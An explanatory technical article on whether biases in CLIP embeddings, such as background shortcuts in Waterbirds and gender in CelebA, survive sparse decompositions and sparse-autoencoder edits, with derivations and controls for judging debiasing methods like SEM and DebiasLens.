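# Do biases in pretrained representations survive in the sparse decompositions used to explain them?

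## Sparse decompositions and three ways a bias can survive in them

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent an input such as a photograph or a sentence. The model, or the part of it that produces the vector, is called the encoder. Programs can search, sort and classify embeddings, but people cannot read them, because a typical one has between 512 and 1,024 entries and a single entry rarely stands for anything a person could name. Interpretability research tries to explain what models compute. One of its methods, sparse decomposition, tries to make embeddings readable by rewriting each one as a short list of weighted components with names like "gull" or "bamboo forest".

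Embeddings also hold associations from their training data, including unwanted ones. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) lists several that earlier studies found in models relating images to text: "doctor" with "male", "nurse" with "female", and "criminal" with particular ethnic groups. Someone who uses a sparse decomposition to learn why a model made a decision needs to know whether such associations survive in it, and whether it would show them. The answer depends on what "survive" means.

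### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes a training set of 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Training pulls the vectors of a matching image and text together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. This creates a shared space where a photograph of a gull lies near the sentence "a photo of a gull". The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

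Zero-shot classification uses this nearness to label images without further training. A user writes one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and embeds the captions with the text encoder. The classifier assigns the image to the category whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

Nothing in this procedure restricts the comparison to the bird. If most pictures of land birds on the web show woods and fields, the vector for "a photo of a landbird" may point partly towards woods and fields, and trees in a photograph will then raise the landbird score whatever the bird is. *SAGE* (2025) defines multimodal spurious bias as the pretrained model's tendency to align both the image's vector and the caption's vector with a feature that the caption leaves out, in this case the land background.

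### Fixed and learned dictionaries

A sparse decomposition approximates an embedding x by

x ≈ Dz + b

where D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column for each available direction, and b is a constant offset. The vector z holds one weight per direction, and nearly all of its entries are zero. A component is one direction together with its weight for a given input. The number of nonzero weights has the name L0, and authors usually report its average over many inputs. Usage varies, unfortunately. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use "L0" for the share of weights that are zero, so that in their tables a higher value means a sparser decomposition.

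The dictionary can be fixed in advance. SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built for CLIP, uses the text embeddings of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases as its directions. With D given, only the weights remain to be found, and a solver searches for the non-negative z that minimises, in essence,

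‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly this term pushes the solver toward short lists.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary instead. It is a small network that takes an embedding in, computes sparse weights, and reconstructs the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

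x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E and the offsets c form the SAE's own encoder, which is separate from the pretrained encoder that produced x. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. D is the decoder, and its columns are the learned directions, or latents. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large collection of embeddings to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. This is the same objective as before, except that the dictionary is now learned rather than fixed. The penalty is known to shrink all the weights, including those that should be large. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest weights for each input.

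Learned dictionaries are large. *ConceptScope* (2025), which describes biases in image datasets, uses an SAE trained on about 1.28 million images to turn CLIP vectors of 1,024 numbers into 32,768 latents. Decompositions also vary widely in sparsity. SpLiCE typically describes an image with 5 to 20 components, while the SAEs of Zaigrajew and colleagues reach about 80% zeros, which leaves more than a thousand active latents in a dictionary of 6,144. In practice, a person reading an explanation that long looks only at the strongest few latents and misses the information in the rest.

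A dictionary built from a fixed list of words has named entries, but it cannot express concepts missing from the list. A learned dictionary can pick up directions nobody thought to list, but someone then has to name them. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff of working on full image embeddings, which carry a richer signal than similarity scores to a list of concepts but have no named vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues name a latent by finding the word whose CLIP embedding lies closest to the latent's direction. They verified a little over 120 concepts from dictionaries with thousands of entries.

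### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Researchers often study it with an artificial dataset. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made one by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

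The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. A classifier that got all of these birds wrong would lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy, if the average weights groups by their share of the training data, as it does in the results of Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, reveals the failure. A standard image network with ordinary training reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but this accuracy did not carry over to new birds on the wrong background.

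Training methods that use each image's group label have since narrowed the gap. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% worst-group accuracy for group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) adds a harder setting for the same dataset, with both minority groups removed from training. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the equivalent dataset for social attributes. The task is to classify hair colour, the spurious attribute is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

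Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the Waterbirds training set, yet it does worse than the network above. Guimard and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 25.0% for one CLIP model and 39.6% for a larger one, with overall accuracies of 82.9% and 86.2%. With two possible answers, 25% is well below chance, so the errors are systematic. The most likely cause is an association between birds and habitats that CLIP learned in its own training. The category names may also contribute, since few people caption a photograph "landbird".

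### Encoded, fused, used

We can ask whether the background bias has survived in the sparse decomposition of one test picture from a minority group, a gull in front of a bamboo forest. The weights below are invented.

Suppose the list gives "gull" a weight of 0.5 and "bamboo forest" a weight of 0.4. The decomposition still encodes the background, in the sense that anyone could read it from the weights. This alone does no harm. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" whenever the gull weight exceeds 0.2 classifies this bird correctly, and would do so against any background that did not change the gull weight.

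A different classifier can fail with the same list of components. Training on the skewed data could easily produce a rule that subtracts 1.5 times the bamboo weight from the gull weight and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. Here the result is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the answer is "landbird". This classifier uses the shortcut, because removing the bamboo changes its answer. Both components are still clean and both labels are still correct. The list is the same for the classifier that works and the one that fails, so it doesn't show which components caused the answer.

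An SAE can also fuse two concepts. If gulls and sea appeared together in nearly every training image, it may learn a mixed component, a single latent whose direction combines the two. Suppose the encoder activates this latent in response to the bird's shape alone. Its weight is then 0.5 both for a gull at sea and for the gull in the bamboo, so the background can't be recovered from the weight, and a classifier that relies on it gets both images right. The concepts are still fused, because the decoder adds some sea to the reconstruction of the gull in the bamboo. A mixed component can also respond to both the bird and the water. Its weight then falls for a gull on land, and a classifier that relies only on a component labeled "gull" misclassifies it, as before, even though it uses no background component.

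A classifier that receives only z cannot use a background that the decomposition does not encode. But the decomposition is an approximation and leaves a remainder, x − x̂. A system that passes on the remainder along with the list can take the background from the remainder, even when the list contains only a gull. The remainder may be large. Bhalla and colleagues found that their word dictionary often reconstructs CLIP embeddings no better, by cosine similarity, than a dictionary of random directions, although zero-shot accuracy holds up well. They attribute the missing part to non-semantic noise. That may be right for most of it, but good average accuracy cannot establish that the remainder contains no background information.

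Measurements on real embeddings also separate what a representation encodes from what a predictor takes from it. Guimard and colleagues wrote prompts that combine 100 professions with a gender or a race, and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property off a representation. For the smaller of their two CLIP models, a probe on the original embeddings recovered gender and race perfectly. A probe on the SAE latents did so with 99.7% and 100% accuracy. Sparse rewriting had removed essentially nothing. They then trained a probe for profession and asked how much gender or race a further probe could recover from its output scores alone:

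| Attribute | From CLIP embeddings | From SAE latents | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.3% | 80.0% | 50% |
| Race | 95.7% | 75.5% | about 14% |

The profession scores carry less of the unwanted attribute when the probe uses latents, though 80% is still well above the 50% expected by chance. These figures are also an imperfect measure of how much the probe uses the attribute. The profession probe was right more than 99% of the time on either representation, so traces of gender in its scores rarely changed its answer. The prompts also stated the gender or race outright, so it is unsurprising that these attributes could be read almost perfectly.

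An image experiment in *HSFM* (2026) is closer to practical use. It trains a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, optimises changes to those embeddings as part of a method for raising worst-group accuracy, and uses an image generator to turn the embeddings back into pictures. In CelebA, some pictures of men without blond hair shifted towards women without blond hair, so the optimised changes affected gender, the spurious attribute, but not hair colour. The experiment used a version of CelebA with deliberately amplified correlations, so it gives little indication of the size of the effect in ordinary data.

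### Where a suspicious component comes from

Suppose an audit of a bird dataset lists "ocean" among the strongest components for the class "waterbird". That component may not reflect a bias in the model, even though it looks like one.

A bias that appears in a decomposition may be a true fact about the dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them, and a decomposition that left this out would be less accurate. Bhalla and colleagues found a naturally occurring case in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where "lilac flowers" came up strongly for monarch butterflies. When they checked, nearly half of the monarch images in the validation set had purple flowers in them. Any correction there should be made to the choice of photographs.

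If the images contain no ocean and the component appears anyway, the association may come from the encoder. Text shows this more cleanly than photographs do, because a prompt contains only what its author put into it. Guimard and colleagues embedded prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" for their 100 professions, with and without a gender, and projected the embeddings onto two dimensions. The prompts that mentioned no gender overlapped with the male ones. Two dimensions leave out most of an embedding, but the overlap cannot come from audited photographs, because the test used none. *CHOQOLATE* calls spurious correlations widespread in CLIP and notes that they directly affect concept bottleneck models, which score a set of named concepts and then classify from those scores.

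Odd components can come from the dictionary rather than the encoder. SpLiCE describes the curly-coated retriever, a breed of dog, as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues count this as a success, and it does describe the dog well, as a black retriever with a poodle's coat. But it is wrong as a list of what the picture contains, because there is no poodle. A vocabulary of one- and two-word phrases has trouble with such names, so the solver combines the nearest words it has. The choice of words also matters, because this vocabulary comes from the most frequent terms in a large set of web captions, which, as its makers acknowledge, has biases of its own. The corresponding artefact in learned dictionaries is the mixed component.

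The last possibility is that a latent has the wrong label, even though the pattern it detects may be perfectly sensible. A latent labelled "ocean" might respond to any flat grey expanse, including an overcast sky or a wet road, and have got that label only because "ocean" was the closest word available. This is mainly a risk for learned dictionaries, whose latents are labelled after training.

Each origin calls for a different remedy and a different check. New photographs will not correct a mislabelled latent, and renaming a latent does not make the encoder less biased. Looking at the images shows whether the ocean is there, while decomposing the same embeddings with a second dictionary shows whether the component depends on the vocabulary. Checking a label requires looking at many inputs that activate the latent, including some without water. A bias can also have more than one origin. The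 monarch photographs did contain purple flowers, but CLIP may also link monarchs with flowers, and only photographs of monarchs away from flowers could reveal that link.

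## Checking whether sparse re-expression removes a bias

Rewriting an embedding as a sparse decomposition does not by itself correct a biased classifier. If the decomposition reconstructs the embedding closely, the classifier gives nearly the same scores and makes nearly the same mistakes on minority groups as before. A short derivation shows why, and how large the reconstruction error must be before an answer can change.

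### Why good reconstruction preserves bias

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of an embedding x by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w is the vector of weights, the score is w·x, plus a constant that makes no difference here. Zero-shot classification with two captions works this way. Let t₁ be the embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" and t₂ the embedding of "a photo of a landbird", both scaled to length 1. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when t₁·x is larger than t₂·x, which is the same as w·x being positive for w = t₁ − t₂. Cosine similarity also divides both scores by the length of x, but that cannot change which is larger.

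Now replace x with its reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b:

w·(Dz + b) = (Dᵀw)·z + w·b

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the sparse weights z. Its weight for component j is w·dⱼ, where dⱼ is the j-th column of the dictionary, and w·b is a constant. Every biased linear classifier on the reconstruction therefore has an exact counterpart on the components. If w points away from the forest direction, a "bamboo forest" component gets a negative weight and pushes the answer towards "landbird", however cleanly the dictionary has separated forest from bird. Nonlinear classifiers have counterparts too, because any function of x̂ is also a function of z, but the linear case is easier to read because each component has a single weight.

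The reconstruction is not exact, so write x = x̂ + e, where e is the error. The two scores differ by w·e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this difference:

|w·x − w·x̂| ≤ ‖w‖‖e‖

In the earlier example of the gull in front of the bamboo forest, suppose the bird contributes +0.04 to the score and the background contributes −0.06 (these numbers are invented). The total is −0.02, so the classifier wrongly answers "landbird". If ‖w‖ is 0.5 and ‖e‖ is 0.02, the reconstruction can change the score by at most 0.01. The new score is between −0.03 and −0.01, so the classifier still answers "landbird". It would do so for any ‖e‖ below 0.04.

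Real reconstructions are rarely that close. One of the SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained sets about 83% of its latents to zero and reaches an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between image embeddings and their reconstructions. For an embedding of length 1, that similarity implies an error of at least 0.077. This raises the limit on the change in score to about 0.039, enough to reverse a score of −0.02. However, the change reaches this limit only if the whole error points along w. In a space of 768 dimensions, an error with no particular relation to w would typically move the score by little more than 0.001.

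Where real errors fall between these extremes has to be measured. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet and then gave it reconstructions. With the SAE just described, it chose the same class as before for 98.7% of images. With an SAE that keeps only 64 latents per image and leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, agreement fell to 93.0%. Even high average agreement can hide changes concentrated in a small group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier could agree on 98.7% of that set and still change its answer for every one of them.

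The derivation is therefore of little use when reconstruction is poor, as it often is with SpLiCE's word dictionary. It can also be of little use for an SAE that reconstructs its own training data well, if the SAE is applied to another kind of input. One SAE trained on images left 0.2% of the variance unexplained for images but 2.6% for captions. Its counterpart trained on captions left 0.1% for captions and 1.5% for images. The reconstruction error on one kind of input may therefore be more than ten times the error published for another.

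### Whether a new classifier finds the bias

The derivation shows that a biased classifier is available on the sparse weights. Someone who trains a new classifier on those weights may end up with a less biased one, and the profession probes in the previous section suggest that this happens. Guimard and colleagues summarise such results in a disentanglement score:

D = 1 − (a_seq − chance) / (a_full − chance)

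Here a_full is the accuracy of a probe that predicts gender or race from the full representation, and a_seq is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the same attribute from the profession probe's output scores alone. D is 1 if the profession scores contain no information about the attribute, and 0 if they predict it as accurately as the full representation does.

The probes need balanced data. Guimard and colleagues combined 20 sentence templates with 100 professions and every gender or race, giving 4,000 prompts for gender and 14,000 for race. Each profession appears equally often with each gender, so gender doesn't help predict the profession. If most of the nurses had been women, a profession probe could have learned to use gender as a clue, and its score would have reflected the prompts as well as the embeddings. With balanced prompts, any trace of gender in the profession scores must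 come from how the representation arranges the two concepts.

In the larger CLIP model, as in the smaller one, probes on the latents still recover profession, gender and race with at least 99% accuracy. Applying the formula to the published accuracies gives these disentanglement scores:

| Attribute and CLIP model | CLIP embeddings | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, smaller model | 0.15 | 0.40 |
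| Gender, larger model | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Race, smaller model | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Race, larger model | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The score rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 for gender and 5.6 to 5.7 for race. The factors for race are large in large part because CLIP's own scores were close to zero. Even on the latents, the profession scores reveal about two thirds or more of the race information that a direct probe finds.

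Sparsity may not be the only cause of the improvement. The SAE has 16,384 latents, while the embeddings have 512 or 768 entries. With that many more inputs, a linear probe has more ways to separate professions without using gender. A random nonlinear expansion to the same width would show how much of the gain comes from width alone.

### How SEM edits a caption

Guimard and colleagues used the same SAEs to build SEM (Sparse Embedding Modulation), a method for reducing bias without retraining CLIP. SEM changes only the caption embeddings (w in the notation above) and leaves the image embeddings (x) unchanged.

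Guimard and colleagues trained one SAE for each CLIP model on 8.5 million captions, without labels for gender, race or background. Each is a Matryoshka SAE, a design by Zaigrajew and colleagues that reconstructs every input at several levels of sparsity during training, here 256 and 512 active latents, and sums the errors. The error bound also applies to captions. For an image embedding of length 1, errors e₁ and e₂ in the two caption embeddings can change the difference between their dot products with the image embedding by at most ‖e₁‖ + ‖e₂‖.

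To edit a caption, SEM first scores how relevant each latent is to it. The content score S(j) is the share of 328 neutral captions, on a wide range of subjects, for which latent j has a lower weight than it has for the caption being edited.

The simplest variant, SEMi, needs no list of biases. A language model writes ten paraphrases of the caption, such as "a depiction of a bird that lives on land" for "landbird", and SEMi takes the median weight of each latent across them. It then computes

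M(j) = S(j)²

new weight = M(j) × median weight + (1 − M(j)) × neutral weight

where the neutral weight is the latent's median over the 328 neutral captions. The decoder turns the new weights back into an embedding, which replaces the caption's original one.

If a "bird" latent scores 0.95 for "landbird", a "forest" latent scores 0.5, and both have a neutral weight of zero, the bird latent keeps 90% of its weight and the forest latent keeps 25%. SEMi reduces the forest latent this much only because the association is weak. If nearly all the paraphrases activated the forest latent more than the neutral captions do, its score would approach 1 and it would keep nearly all its weight, because SEMi cannot distinguish an association that CLIP makes consistently from part of the caption's meaning.

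A second variant, SEMb, adds captions that describe the unwanted attribute, about 20 for each of its values, such as "a portrait of a man". A latent gets a high bias score if one value activates it strongly compared with both the neutral captions and the captions for the other values. The multiplier becomes

M(j) = (1 + S_content(j) − S_bias(j))²

A latent keeps its weight if its content relevance and bias scores are equal. If a latent has full content relevance, no bias and a neutral weight of zero, its weight quadruples. SEMbi uses the same formula and takes its content scores from the paraphrases.

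### Separating the edit from the reconstruction

SEMi does three things to a caption: it paraphrases it, passes the paraphrases through an SAE, and changes the latents. A comparison between plain CLIP and SEMi mixes the effects of all three. Guimard and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions. One takes the median of the paraphrases' CLIP embeddings, entry by entry, with no SAE. The other takes the median of their SAE latents and decodes it with every M(j) set to 1, so that no latent is modulated. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each version on Waterbirds and on the CelebA hair-colour task:

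| Caption embedding | Waterbirds, larger model | CelebA, larger model | Waterbirds, smaller model | CelebA, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 39.6% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 61.2% |
| Median of CLIP embeddings | 40.0% | 55.8% | 56.3% | 60.1% |
| Median of latents, unmodulated | 35.7% | 64.0% | 21.0% | 60.9% |
| Full SEMi | 52.3% | 74.5% | 49.8% | 61.1% |

On Waterbirds with the larger model (ViT-L/14), the unmodulated version does slightly worse than plain CLIP, so passing the captions through the SAE did not remove the background bias. The last two rows differ essentially only in the modulation, so the rise from 35.7% to 52.3% is good evidence that changing the latents helped. The modulation also lowered accuracy over all the birds from 87.2% to 83.2%.

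With the smaller model (ViT-B/16), SEMi raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from plain CLIP's 25.0% to 49.8%, but the median of ordinary CLIP embeddings over paraphrased captions reaches 56.3% without an SAE. Much of this model's problem apparently lay in the wording of the captions. The larger model gained almost nothing from paraphrasing alone, so wording matters less for it.

On CelebA, the paraphrases made results worse. Earlier work cited in *SegDebias* (2025) found that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features when it classifies hair colour. With the larger model, paraphrasing alone cut worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 55.8%. The SAE and the modulation recovered most of this loss, but full SEMi still ended below plain CLIP, so the edit looks successful only when compared with paraphrasing alone.

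The unmodulated version also alters the reconstruction slightly, because a latent that is active in fewer than half of the paraphrases has a median of zero and is lost before any modulation. Taking the median of ordinary embeddings doesn't have this effect, because their entries are rarely zero. Losing these latents may help explain why accuracy on Waterbirds drops from 56.3% to 21.0% with the smaller model, far more than one would expect from a faithful reconstruction. Poor reconstruction of these particular captions could also be responsible. Encoding and decoding a single caption, with no paraphrases, would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

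The comparison also does not show what happened to the images. Their embeddings still contain the background, and SEMi changed only the direction of the caption embeddings they are compared with. A user who writes new captions and does not edit their embeddings gets the old bias back.

### Results with a list of biases

SEM does better when it is given the association to reduce. On Waterbirds with the larger model, Guimard and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 63.1% for SEMb and 68.4% for SEMbi. Orthogonal projection, which removes the bias directions from the dense caption embedding, reached 47.7%. On CelebA, SEMb raised the larger model's worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 82.4%. Differences of less than a point probably mean little, since a second run of SEMb on Waterbirds gave 62.4%. SEM was not the best method with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, where a calibrated form of projection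 reached 70.4% on Waterbirds, against 57.7% for SEMb.

SEMb works on a single caption, so its natural control would be that caption's unmodulated reconstruction, but the published tests vary the formula instead. One variant drops the content score, so SEMb only weakens the latents associated with the bias. This lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.4% to 44.5% with the larger model and from 43.3% to 8.1% with the smaller one. The latents that score high for background evidently also carry information about the birds, and Guimard and colleagues describe these content features as entangled. But on CelebA with the smaller model, the same change raises worst-group accuracy from 71.1% to 75.0%.

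The intermediate versions are equally informative for image search. The researchers searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, with queries such as "a photo of a criminal", and compared the racial mix of the top 500 results with that of the whole collection. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes match. With the smaller model, full SEMi lowered the divergence from 0.237 to 0.170, but the median of ordinary embeddings lowered it to 0.143 and the unmodulated latents to 0.139. Modulating the latents therefore gave a worse match than leaving them unchanged, and the larger model shows the same pattern. Modulation did help with gender on UTKFace, another set of faces, where the divergence was 0.134 for plain CLIP, 0.088 for the unmodulated latents and 0.065 for full SEMi.

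A further test measured whether SEMb brings captions such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" closer together. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.956 to 0.974. For unit vectors, this reduces the distance by only about a quarter. A linear probe needs only a consistent difference in direction, so it might well still distinguish the edited captions.

### Reconstruction damage that looks like debiasing

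The same control matters when the edit applies to images. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, attached an SAE to the last layer of CLIP's image encoder and trained it on face photographs. They looked for latents that are active in nearly all images of one group and not in those of the others, and set the strongest to zero. Their method, DebiasLens, then passes on a mixture of the edited reconstruction and the original embedding:

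x′ = αx̂ + (1 − α)x

With α set to 1, only the reconstruction is used. The researchers measured how far the gender balance of search results departs from equal shares. Switching off the gender latents reduced this skew from 18.8 to 10.5, while switching off randomly chosen latents reduced it to 10.6. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from replacing the embedding with a reconstruction, and the choice of latents made little difference.

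The reconstruction had lost much more than gender. With α at 1, accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised kinds of object, fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. Training an SAE on faces does little to make it preserve the differences between a church and a parachute, and the resulting embedding probably contains less information of most kinds, including gender. The error bound offers no protection in this case. An and colleagues used α = 0.6 in their main experiments, which kept ImageNette accuracy at 97.5%. At that setting, the skew was 13.9 with the gender latents off and 14.1 with random ones off.

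For other attributes, the choice of latents did matter. With α at 1, age skew was 72.7 with the age latents turned off and 90.1 with random latents turned off. For race, the figures were 43.5 and 57.6. A random control can therefore provide evidence for an edit as well as against it.

There is also a way to edit an embedding without putting any reconstruction error into the result. In the baseline that Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tested, the edited embedding is

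x′ = x − Σ zⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected latents only. If nobody selects a latent, the result is exactly x. Any change must therefore come from the edit, and the remainder e passes through untouched. On CelebA, removing 16 latents selected for gender lowered the worst group's ROC-AUC for hair colour from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. Reconstruction error cannot explain that loss, so the selected latents must have carried information about hair. The drawback of subtraction is that any gender information in the remainder also passes through.

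### Measuring all three versions

Comparing each group's accuracy on the original embedding, the unedited reconstruction and the edited reconstruction shows how the decomposition and the edit each affected a bias. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) makes this comparison for images. It splits CLIP embeddings into 50 concepts with a method based on singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and removes the concepts it identifies as spurious. On Waterbirds, the reconstruction from all 50 concepts had about the same average accuracy as the original embeddings, and removing the background concepts improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. The dictionary is not an SAE, but the procedure is the same for any dictionary.

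If worst-group accuracy is 40% on the originals, 39% on the unedited reconstructions and 60% on the edited ones, the edit produced the gain. If the figures are 40%, 58% and 60%, most of the gain came from the reconstruction, and the next step is to check an unrelated task for a drop like the one on ImageNette. If they are 40%, 25% and 45%, the edit added 20 points, but 15 of those only recovered what the reconstruction had lost.

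The comparison is valid only if the classifier, the captions and the test images stay the same in all three measurements. Paraphrased captions need a separate measurement without the SAE. Reporting the reconstruction error for each group also helps, because SAE training minimises the average error, which may stay high for combinations that are rare in the training data, such as gulls in bamboo. Each edit also needs to be compared with a random edit of the same size. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which removes latents inside the image encoder, includes such random controls and also compares its edits with removing the encoder's original neurons.

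Keeping the classifier fixed shows whether the existing bias survives reconstruction. Anyone who plans to train a new classifier on the sparse weights should also train the same kind of classifier on the original embeddings, using the same data, and compare the two group by group.

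## How correlated concepts become one component

An SAE can learn a mixed component, such as the latent that fused gull and sea in the earlier example, because combining two concepts that often appear together can lower the training loss.

### The saving from a joint component

Suppose that waterbirds and water appear together in 45% of a set of photographs, each appears alone in 5%, and neither appears in the remaining 45%. Suppose also that the encoder represents each concept as a vector of length 1, the two vectors are at right angles, and a concept always has the same strength when it is present. The embedding of a photograph is then the sum of the vectors for the concepts it shows.

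One possible dictionary has a component for each of the two concepts. Another has those two components and a joint one that points halfway between them. Both dictionaries reconstruct every photograph exactly. The joint component needs a weight of √2, or about 1.41, because the sum of two unit vectors at right angles has that length.

| Photograph shows | Share | Active components, separate | Active components, joint | Sum of weights, separate | Sum of weights, joint |
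|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird and water | 45% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Waterbird only | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water only | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.74 |

The joint component cuts the average L0 from 1.0 to 0.55 and the sum of the weights, which the L1 penalty measures, from 1.0 to about 0.74. Both dictionaries reconstruct without error, so an SAE with an L1 penalty reaches a lower loss by fusing the concepts. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but fusing the concepts lowers its reconstruction error when k is small. With k = 1, the joint dictionary still loses nothing, while the separate components lose either the bird or the water in 45% of the photographs.

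An ordinary SAE encoder can compute these weights. If s and t are the strengths of waterbird and water in the embedding, the joint weight is √2·ReLU(s + t − 1) and the weight for a waterbird alone is ReLU(s − t). The waterbird-alone component is zero whenever there is water in the picture, so it misses nine waterbirds out of ten. Someone who looked at the images that activate it would still see only waterbirds and might well label it "waterbird".

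If the pair appears in a share p of the images, the joint component lowers L0 by p and L1 by (2 − √2)p, or about 0.59p. For two rare concepts that appear together in one image per thousand, this reduction is tiny, even if they never appear apart. A dictionary has a limited number of components, and a joint component takes the place of one that could represent something else, so training gains most from joint components for common pairs. A strong spurious correlation between two common concepts creates such a pair. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists such composite latents among the known side effects of sparsity, along with the opposite fault, where a general concept such as punctuation splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

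### Correlated factors in earlier disentanglement research

Before SAEs became common, researchers studied a similar problem in work on disentanglement, which aimed to learn representations in which each latent stands for one property of the data, such as an object's size or colour. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A second training term pushes those numbers towards statistical independence. Most tests used synthetic images in which every property varied independently. Träuble, Creager and colleagues tested what happened when the properties were correlated in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021).

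The study used three image datasets in which each image's properties are known exactly. In one of them, Shapes3D, the researchers sampled the training images so that object size increased with viewing angle, and they varied the strength of this correlation. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models, using six VAE methods, each with six settings and five random seeds per setting. With the follow-up experiments, the study included 4,260 models.

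A pairwise entanglement score measured how hard two properties were to separate in the latents. At the strongest correlation in Shapes3D, the score for size and viewing angle was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. As the correlation weakened, the score fell to 0.26 and then 0.13, and it was 0.08 when there was no correlation. The effect was much smaller in the other two datasets, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 in one and 0.20 against 0.16 in the other.

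The models still encoded both size and angle. The one that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely could even reconstruct combinations of the two that it had never seen. But under strong correlation, one latent typically followed the trend of size and angle rising together, and another followed departures from that trend, so neither latent represented size or angle alone.

Träuble and colleagues also proved that a model that assumes independent latents must entangle correlated properties to match the data exactly. A disentangled model with independent latents would generate every combination of size and angle, including those missing from the training data, and so would fit the data less well. SAEs do not assume independent latents, so the proof does not apply to them. In both cases, however, the representation a person would want gets a worse training score than an entangled one.

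The remedies in the study used extra information. Using labels for 100 images to correct the two entangled latents after training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single property often gave perfect disentanglement, even under strong correlation. The researchers also warn that standard disentanglement measures can miss one entangled pair because they score all the properties together. An SAE's average quality score could likewise hide a component that combines bird and background.

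### Too few latents

The joint component in the bird example was a third one, so the dictionary needed room for it. A dictionary with too few latents mixes concepts for a different reason. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this effect hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose the SAE had only one latent for the bird photographs. If the latent points exactly along "waterbird", the reconstruction omits the water wherever it appears, and the average squared error is 0.5. If it points halfway between "waterbird" and "water", it reconstructs the two concepts perfectly when they appear together and partly when either appears alone. The average squared error is then 0.05, a tenth as large. The mixed latent is therefore better on reconstruction error alone, without any sparsity penalty.

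The correlation need not be nearly so strong. In one case that Chanin and colleagues analysed, one concept appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with a second concept in 10%, and the second never appears alone. A latent without offsets that points exactly along the first concept has an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the second concept lowers the error to about 0.07. The error is lowest between the two concepts' true directions, so training moves the latent away from the first concept's direction even if it starts there.

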